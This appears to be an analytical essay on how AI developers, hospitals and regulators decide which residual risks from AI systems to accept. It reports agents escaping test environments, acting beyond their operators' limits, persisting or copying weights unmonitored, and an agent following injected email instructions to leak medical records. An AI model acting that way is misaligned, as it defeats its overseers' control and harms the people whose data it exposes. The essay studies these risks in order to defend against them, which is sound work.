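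OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It sets two thresholds in each area. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during its development.

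The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists five criteria that a danger must meet before it counts under OpenAI's framework. It must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability is understandable, since nobody can apply a threshold to something they can't measure, but it can also exclude a danger because no one has found a way to test for it.

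OpenAI had to consider its higher threshold in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing. OpenAI had not shown that Astra had these capabilities. Acting because a capability can't be ruled out adds a safety margin, which is sensible where the tests are weak and the possible harm is large.

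The *Preparedness Framework* is less clear about how good safeguards must be once a threshold is reached. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much assurance they must provide, so OpenAI hasn't committed itself to much. This is a serious gap in an acceptance criterion, because a developer needs a rule for deciding when safeguards are good enough as well as a threshold for when they are needed.

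Before Anthropic changed its approach, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The policy linked thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons needed the ASL-3 standards, which covered misuse of the model and theft of its weights.

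In February 2026 Anthropic introduced the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, with new measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July. Its main sections cover industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance, while notes on the ASLs are in an appendix. This structure suggests Anthropic now relies more on arguments about particular models than on fixed safety levels. A risk report can cover who uses a model and how well the safeguards work, which a capability score leaves out. But it is harder for outsiders to predict what Anthropic will do when a model becomes more capable.

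Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025, covers misuse as well as models that act against their developers' intentions. DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds in its tests so that it has warning before a model reaches a critical level. It links the critical levels to recommended levels of security for the model's weights.

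These voluntary thresholds are becoming part of legal compliance. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The company kept its *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

### Protection of model weights

A model's weights are the parameters it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A thief can run it without the developer's filters or usage limits and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which removes the safeguards that made the residual risk acceptable. Developers therefore link the security of the weights to the model's capabilities, and this is the most direct role of AI security in these frameworks.

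The Code requires each developer to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to resist, which must include insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. This is more specific than the UK code, which requires systems to withstand attacks without specifying the attackers. Naming them also shows part of the residual risk. If the goal covers criminal gangs but not the most capable intelligence services, the developer has accepted the risk that one of those services steals the model.

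A developer doesn't have to meet this commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing the less capable model. But if one company publishes the weights of a very capable model, the commitment ends for every weaker model, including some that were worth protecting until then.

### Why capability is only a proxy for risk

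A capability threshold doesn't measure how likely or how severe a harm is. Suppose two developers have models that are equally good at finding flaws in software. One gives its model to a few dozen security teams, much as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, and the other publishes the weights. The risks are very different even though the models get the same score.

Even capability is hard to determine. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier system can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools it has and what other systems it works with. A model that fails a hacking task alone may succeed with a better search tool. The harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, what else stops them and how quickly the victims can defend themselves. A model that finds security flaws may reduce the risk if defenders use it before attackers do.

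Developers use capabilities as a proxy for risk because they can test them before release, whereas they can't test how many criminals will want to use a model next year. If a model can't help with a dangerous task at all, that is also strong evidence that it adds little risk there, whatever criminals want. The proxy works much less well once a model passes the capability threshold, because the risk then depends mostly on access and safeguards. Quantitative risk models estimate expected harm from capability, but their estimates are still too rough to settle a release decision.

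### Marginal risk and a chain of small steps

Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds compared with a chosen baseline. Suppose a developer may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the risk of the previous model. If each of the next ten releases adds exactly 5%, they all pass, but the tenth model carries about 63% more risk than the original (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). After fifteen such releases, the risk would have more than doubled.

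Whether this matters depends on the starting risk, which a percentage increase doesn't show. If the original model had a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a catastrophe each year, the tenth has a chance of 1.6 in a million, which may still be tolerable. If the original chance was one in 1,000, it has risen to 1.6 in 1,000, which makes a bad situation considerably worse.

Nobody could reliably measure a 5% increase in risk. Human and simulated experts' estimates of how much AI adds to the risk of ransomware sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. A developer will therefore tend to find "no significant increase" at every release, and can do so honestly.

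If two rival companies each use the other's latest model as the baseline, risk can drift upward even when both follow their own rules, because each new model can be 5% riskier than the rival's latest. GAMAB avoids this drift because it allows no increase in risk from one transport system to the next.

A good argument for considering marginal risk is that if a similar model is already free to download, a developer that withholds its own prevents little harm and may deprive people of something useful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* therefore lets the company lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must conclude that lowering them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's current policy also has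 an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

These conditions slow the drift but don't stop it, since one developer can stay slightly safer than another while both become less safe. A fixed baseline would stop it. For example, OpenAI's baseline in biology is the tools available in 2021, and it compares the help a model gives a novice with the help those tools gave. If a developer allowed at most 10% more risk than its original model posed, the second 5% step would exceed the limit, because the total increase would be 10.25%.

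A fixed baseline gets harder to use as it ages. By 2030, few people will be able to say how far a novice could have got with the tools of 2021. A fixed baseline also doesn't show whether withholding a particular model would do any good. It is sensible to use the fixed baseline to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and a comparison with the present day to judge what withholding the model would achieve. A developer might then have to admit that it is releasing a model when the total risk is too high, which is more informative than reporting that the model adds another 5% to the risk.

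The Code also lets developers justify reporting less often on a new model by showing that it is a "similarly safe or safer model" when compared with a "safe reference model". The accepted level of risk could drift upward in the same way if this comparison tolerated small increases and each new model became the reference for the next.

### When ten acceptable risks add up

Ten risks that are acceptable separately can be unacceptable together. Suppose the hiring system brings benefits worth £100,000 a year and has ten risks, each with an expected harm of £20,000 a year. If the provider counts the full benefits against each risk separately, it will accept all ten, because the benefits are five times the expected harm from each. But the total expected harm is £200,000 a year, twice the benefits.

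A provider can also bring a large risk under its limit by dividing it into smaller ones. If the limit is a 1% chance of serious harm per year, a 5% risk exceeds it, but the same risk passes if it is listed as ten separate hazards of 0.5% each. This could happen unintentionally, because people describe hazards at different levels of detail. Article 9 and the Code both guard against it by requiring providers to judge the overall risk as well as each individual risk.

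To make that judgement, the provider needs to know how the risks are related. Suppose there are ten risks, each with a 1% chance of happening in a year:

| Relation between the ten risks | Chance that at least one happens | Number of harms in a bad year |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen in the same year | 10% | One |
| They are independent | 9.6% | Usually one |
| They all have the same cause | 1% | Ten |

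Every row has the same average, one harm per ten years. But a hospital might cope with one failure every decade and be overwhelmed by ten failures in one week. Attacks often look like the bottom row, because someone who steals an administrator's password can cause many kinds of harm at once. A provider that assumes that harms occur independently will then expect bad years too often and prepare for too little damage in each.

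The harms may also have no common unit. The hiring system might expose people's medical histories, reject disabled applicants unfairly and rank a cheat above an honest applicant. A provider can count each of these, but adding them requires deciding how many leaked records are as bad as one unfair rejection. Article 9 requires the overall judgement but gives no method for making it. The article also applies to one system at a time, so if 500 employers use 20 different products that all disadvantage the same applicants, no provider has to assess the combined effect on those applicants.

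### Limited, justified and modifiable

*Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, October 2026) takes a different approach and describes the conditions that an acceptable residual risk should meet. It covers robots that keep learning after deployment and the harm they might do when they act against human values. Van Lier and colleagues argue that nobody can completely align a robot with human values, and that even a closely aligned one might learn something unacceptable. In their view, a robot's residual risk is acceptable only if it is limited and justified, and if people can still change their assessment of it. They leave open how this would work for systems based on language models.

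Their example is a playground. Children will fall however carefully someone builds it, so the builder keeps the climbing frames low, puts soft ground underneath and removes sharp edges. Calling the playground safe just because most falls do little damage would still be misleading. People would also want to know how often children fall, who is most at risk and whether the builder could reasonably have done more.

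Risk is limited when the harm has credible limits. Besides likelihood and severity, van Lier and colleagues consider how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them and whether small risks could accumulate. Justification depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation. A popular product can still fail this condition, for example because the people it endangers don't know about it or have no alternative. The assessment has to be modifiable because circumstances change. For example, as summers get hotter, children have burned themselves on playground equipment that used to be harmless.

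Suppose a town has a 2.5-metre climbing frame over soft ground and expects one broken arm a year. The frame seems to meet all three conditions, because broken arms heal, the children who take the risk are the ones who enjoy the frame, their parents can see how high it is, and the town can remove it. But it would arguably still meet them at three broken arms a year, and so would a 1.5-metre frame that prevented most of the injuries but bored the older children. The town therefore can't choose between the frames using these conditions alone. Van Lier and colleagues also want risks reduced "as far as reasonably possible", but this is close to ALARP and leaves the same room for disagreement about what is reasonable.

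They also write that a low probability doesn't make a catastrophic or irreversible harm acceptable. Taken literally, this would require the town to close the playground, since a child can die after falling from even a very low frame. The town has to treat some probabilities as too small to count, but the three conditions include no threshold for this.

The conditions are more useful for rejecting a risk than for accepting one. In the earlier example, a woman's violent former partner might trick the email agent into revealing her new address. If he then killed her, the harm would be irreversible. She gains almost nothing from the agent, had no say in the decision and may not know that the agent exists. The company can reject that risk without calculating anything, and should prevent the agent from accessing her address.

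The third condition is relevant to the release of model weights. A developer that revises its assessment of a model can switch the model off if it runs only on the developer's own servers, but can't recall copies of published weights. Van Lier and colleagues want each stage of a robot's introduction to leave people able to adapt or stop, and publishing weights doesn't allow that. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, which is another reason to protect them.

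For ordinary business risks, the conditions do much less to determine what is acceptable. The company can replace the money it loses to refund fraud against the email agent. The loss falls on the company that chose to use the agent, and it stops when somebody switches the agent off. This is true whether the loss is £5,000 or £50,000 a year, so the directors still have to choose how much loss to accept.

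## Who accepts the remaining risk and when the decision is reopened

The mail-order company itself loses money if its directors make a bad decision about how much refund fraud to accept. With many AI systems, a bad decision would harm people outside the organization that made it. A risk owner needs the authority to accept a risk, but does not have to be one of the people it would harm, or even know who they are.

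### Owners, beneficiaries and people at risk

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to schedule appointments. The agent reads referral letters and patients' emails, opens medical records to see how urgent each case is, and sends patients their appointment dates. An attacker could email it hidden instructions to send records to an outside address.

The hospital's chief operating officer is the risk owner. With the agent, the hospital needs fewer clerks, the supplier earns fees, and some patients see a doctor sooner. A leak would mostly harm the people whose records the agent can open. Some of them last visited the hospital ten years ago and gain nothing from the agent.

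The officer's interests may also differ from the hospital's. If the chance of a leak is 10% a year, an officer who stays for two years has an 81% chance of leaving before one happens (0.9²). Shorter waiting lists will help her career straight away. Naming a risk owner is still useful because somebody then has to answer for the decision, but it doesn't ensure that she gives enough weight to the harm to patients.

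### The argument for letting organisations decide

The UK code lets operators apply their own risk tolerance, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves it to organisations, communities and regulators to set risk tolerance. The usual argument for letting an organisation decide is that it knows its own circumstances best and bears the loss if it decides badly.

The first premise is mostly true of the hospital. Its managers know how many records the agent needs and whether the clerks could take over if it stopped. A regulator would have to learn this separately for every hospital. The managers know much less about the model, which the supplier may replace.

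The second premise is about incentives. An organisation that pays for its own mistakes has a good reason to estimate risks carefully, as the mail-order company does with refund fraud. But suppose a leak at the hospital would cost the hospital £400,000 in legal fees, fines and repairs, and cost patients £2 million in fraud, lost jobs and distress, so far as money can measure these. The agent saves the hospital £150,000 a year. With a 10% chance of a leak, the yearly figures are:

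| | Hospital only | Hospital and patients |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from the agent | £150,000 | £150,000 |
| Expected cost to the hospital | −£40,000 | −£40,000 |
| Expected cost to patients | Not counted | −£200,000 |
| Balance | £110,000 | −£90,000 |

The hospital could therefore accept the risk after an honest calculation, even though the agent does more harm than good overall. Shorter waits might be worth more than £90,000 a year to patients, in which case the agent would do more good than harm. But the patients who get earlier appointments may not be the ones whose records leak.

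The first premise is still a good reason to let the hospital choose its protective measures, even if someone else limits the risk it may impose on patients. In aviation, for example, the regulator sets the limit for catastrophic failures and the manufacturer designs an aircraft that meets it.

A health regulator could set a risk limit for medical records, although a single limit for both shoe shops and hospitals would make no sense. This would be consistent with NIST's framework, which includes regulators among those who may decide how much risk is acceptable.

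### Protection for people who had no say

The simplest remedy is to tell people about the remaining risk, as the UK code requires operators to do for users. Some developers also publish model cards or system cards describing a model's intended uses and limitations, though Ziosi and colleagues report uneven adoption. But a notice to users wouldn't reach former patients, and a patient waiting for a cancer appointment is unlikely to change hospitals because of the scheduling software. The hospital might also treat the notice as consent. Disclosure would be more useful if patients could stop the agent from opening their records. Letting them book by telephone wouldn't be enough if the agent could still open those records.

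If the hospital were liable to patients for the whole £2 million, its balance would be −£90,000 a year, and it would have to make the agent safer or switch it off. No outsider would need to understand how the hospital schedules appointments. But victims have to prove their claims, and someone whose identity is stolen two years later may be unable to show which leak was responsible. If patients recover only a fifth of their losses, the hospital's expected payments to them fall to £40,000 a year. Its balance is then £70,000 a year, so it has a financial reason to keep the agent as it is.

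Insurance can provide money to pay victims, and an insurer might charge less if the hospital restricted the agent's access. But the insurer has to estimate the same uncertain risk. If it covers 500 hospitals that use the same model, one attack could also produce 500 claims in a week. So the insurer may cap its payments or exclude such attacks, and patients would lose cover for the largest leaks.

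The hospital could also ask a panel of patients whether shorter waits are worth the risk, since this is a judgement about values and engineers have no special expertise in it. Choosing the panel is difficult. Van Lier and colleagues discuss a similar problem, who may legitimately choose a robot's values when not everyone can take part, and warn that whoever chooses may not represent all views. Suppose one patient in 200 is hiding from a violent former partner. A random panel of 12 has only about a 6% chance of including one (1 − 0.995¹²). The hospital could deliberately recruit people who would suffer most from a leak, but then it would have to decide how much extra weight to give their views.

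A regulator could instead set a limit. The main objection is that it may be impossible to tell whether a hospital meets it. If the rule allowed at most one record in 10,000 to leak each year, an undetected leak would look the same as no leak, and past results would be weak evidence about next year's attacks. A limit on access, such as 50 records an hour for an agent, is much easier to check. But an attacker who controlled the agent from 6 p.m. on Friday to 6 a.m. on Monday could still open 3,000 records, so the regulator would probably need a weekly limit as well. Limits that suit a small hospital might also stop a large one from booking its appointments.

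Despite these problems, limiting access is the best of these remedies for the most serious harms. It protects patients who never read a notice and couldn't prove a claim. Liability can then give the hospital a reason to do better than the limit requires.

### The dispute over Cathedral's intrusion

People can agree that an attack happened and still disagree about how serious it was. On 26 October 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral was testing under an Anthropic programme that lets outside researchers look for flaws. The agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, HR and IT, not through Anthropic's Claude models. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems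 in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the breach exposed weaknesses in enterprise security. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said Cathedral never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

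The two companies also describe the effort differently. Anthropic said that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Both accounts could be true if the 12 hours cover only the route that worked. An unnamed official in the Trump administration told the Washington Post that if a new company could do this, "the Chinese aren't far behind".

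Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Anthropic was describing the harm from this intrusion, which was limited because Cathedral reported what it found and Anthropic shut off Cathedral's access the same day. The official was worried about what a hostile government could do by the same route. An intrusion can do little harm and still be good evidence that the residual risk is higher than the company thought. Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws. But its monitoring had flagged only some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, so a more cautious intruder might have escaped notice.

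Anthropic benefits if the intrusion looks minor, because its customers trust it with their data, while Cathedral sells security and benefits if the intrusion looks serious. Tangermann reports that investors value Cathedral at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies have hired it. Neither company can speak for an employee whose salary Cathedral's agents could read.

It would help to separate the facts from the judgement about how much they matter. An investigator with access to the logs and no stake in the result should establish what the agents reached and what an attacker could have done with it. The company can then apply a severity scale it set before the incident, preferably after asking employees and customers how much different kinds of exposure would harm them.

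The US agencies NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) make similar recommendations in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The guidance covers agents that misbehave, not break-ins like Cathedral's, but it advises developers to establish severity scores and work with independent external auditors. The agencies list severity scores among the areas that need future work, so the guidance doesn't yet give developers a finished scale.

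Independent auditors may be hard to find. In Johnson (2026), *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, critics argue that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and private research organisations, and ask why they don't use established cybersecurity firms. A larger firm would still have a reason to be lenient if the developer chose and paid it. To avoid this, a regulator could choose the auditor and bill the developer.

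### Acceptance with an expiry date

The hospital's risk owner accepted the risk from one version of a model, with certain permissions, given the attacks known at the time. The model, its permissions and the known attacks can all change without anyone deciding again whether to accept the risk. Van Lier and colleagues require that people be able to change their assessment of a risk, but this does little good if nobody has a reason to reassess it.

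The risk owner can set an end date and conditions when she accepts the risk. For example, she could allow the agent to schedule appointments until 30 June, with the current model and access to at most 50 records an hour. If nobody renews the decision by then, the agent loses its access and the clerks take over. If the agent kept running until somebody objected, a busy manager would probably leave it running.

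Some changes should reopen the decision before that date:

| Change | Example at the hospital | Effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | An updated model is much better at searching doctors' notes | An attacker who controls the agent can find sensitive diagnoses faster |
| New privileges | The hospital lets the agent send records to other hospitals | Hidden instructions can use the new route to send records out |
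| New attack | Someone publishes a wording that gets past the email filter | More attempts succeed |
| Incident or near-miss | The agent tries to email a record to a stranger and the mail server blocks it | The hospital may be relying on one defence where it thought it had two |

The hospital also needs a new risk estimate when attackers become more capable, even if its own system hasn't changed. It may have accepted a weakness because a skilled person would need weeks to find it, but AI agents might find it in hours.

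The near-miss is the easiest of these to ignore. NIST, NSA and CISA define it as an event that didn't become an incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Suppose the hospital had estimated that the model follows one hidden instruction in 100, and that the mail server fails to block one forbidden email in 100. If the two failures are independent, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If an attacker has now found a wording that the model always follows, one attempt in 100 succeeds. The risk is 100 times higher, although no patient has lost anything yet. A manager who records the blocked email only as a success for the mail server will miss the increase.

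Reopening the decision too often can also lead the risk owner to sign without reading, for example if the supplier updates the model every month and each update requires a full review. Repeating a fixed set of tests after each update is more practical, with a full review only if the results get worse or the agent gains new access. Employees who like the agent may also avoid reporting a near-miss if they expect the hospital to switch the agent off, so the hospital should log blocked actions automatically. The end date helps catch gradual changes that no single event reveals, such as the agent's spread from three clinics to 30.

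### Restarting an agent after an incident

Johnson reports that in the summer before the October practices, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. NIST, NSA and CISA call such events control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that break its operator's limits. The agencies count a prompt injection as an instruction, so they don't consider it the primary cause of a control incident. The practices therefore mainly address harm that agents do without an attacker. The hospital's leak would fall outside the definition, but the hospital would face the same decision about when to restart.

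Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, lists the ten practices under five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The only recovery practice is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes activity. Containment means the restrictions that keep an agent inside its permitted environment.

Switching off the agent stops the immediate harm but doesn't fix the weakness it used. The agencies advise developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities, so closing the one route the agent took isn't enough. Developers should also look for ways an agent could persist or communicate without permission, especially channels through which it could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. Otherwise a developer might shut down one copy of an agent and leave another running.

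At the hospital, engineers could disconnect the real records, resend the agent the email that caused the leak, and check that nothing leaves the test system. They could then try other wordings and routes, and cancel any passwords the agent had used, before restoring its access one clinic at a time. The risk owner would need to see the results before making a new decision, because the earlier acceptance was based on protections that had just failed.

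According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to hear about the risks and then be more personally involved in pausing and restarting projects. An executive has the authority to delay a project, which an engineer on the night shift may lack. But executives are also under the most pressure to meet a release date, so they shouldn't be the only ones who check whether containment works.

The check can be weak. The agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models under test. Chris Painter, the president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is so much data. If an AI monitor missed the first escape, a clean report from the same monitor is poor evidence that the agent can't escape again.

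Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The objection is serious because a company hacked by an escaped agent never agreed to the test and may never have heard of the developer. The agencies advise developers to set up channels for reports from affected outsiders, coordinate with them, notify the government and share information publicly. But the advice is voluntary, and a victim can't make a developer follow it.

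### The Mythos releases

Anthropic made two different release decisions about the same class of model within about two months. Both concerned the harm people could do with the model, not attacks on Anthropic's systems. In April 2026 the company limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. These organisations received it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

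A rule based only on capability would have led to much the same decision both times. The main visible difference was how Anthropic treated the risk. In April it limited who could use the model, and in June it limited what most people could do with it. The delay also gave defenders some time to fix flaws. This helped the selected organisations and anyone who used the software they fixed, but a hospital with an obscure scheduling program may have gained nothing before general release.

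Epoch AI, an outside research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The difference matters to a risk owner because a model that mainly exploits known flaws is most dangerous to organisations that are slow to install updates.

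Anthropic made both decisions itself, although it earns money from a general release and other organisations would suffer most of the attacks. It may well have been right both times, but those organisations had to rely on its judgement. Anthropic can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model, because it hasn't published the weights. If attackers learned to disguise hacking requests so that the safeguards no longer sent those requests to the weaker model, Anthropic would have a good reason to reopen its June decision.
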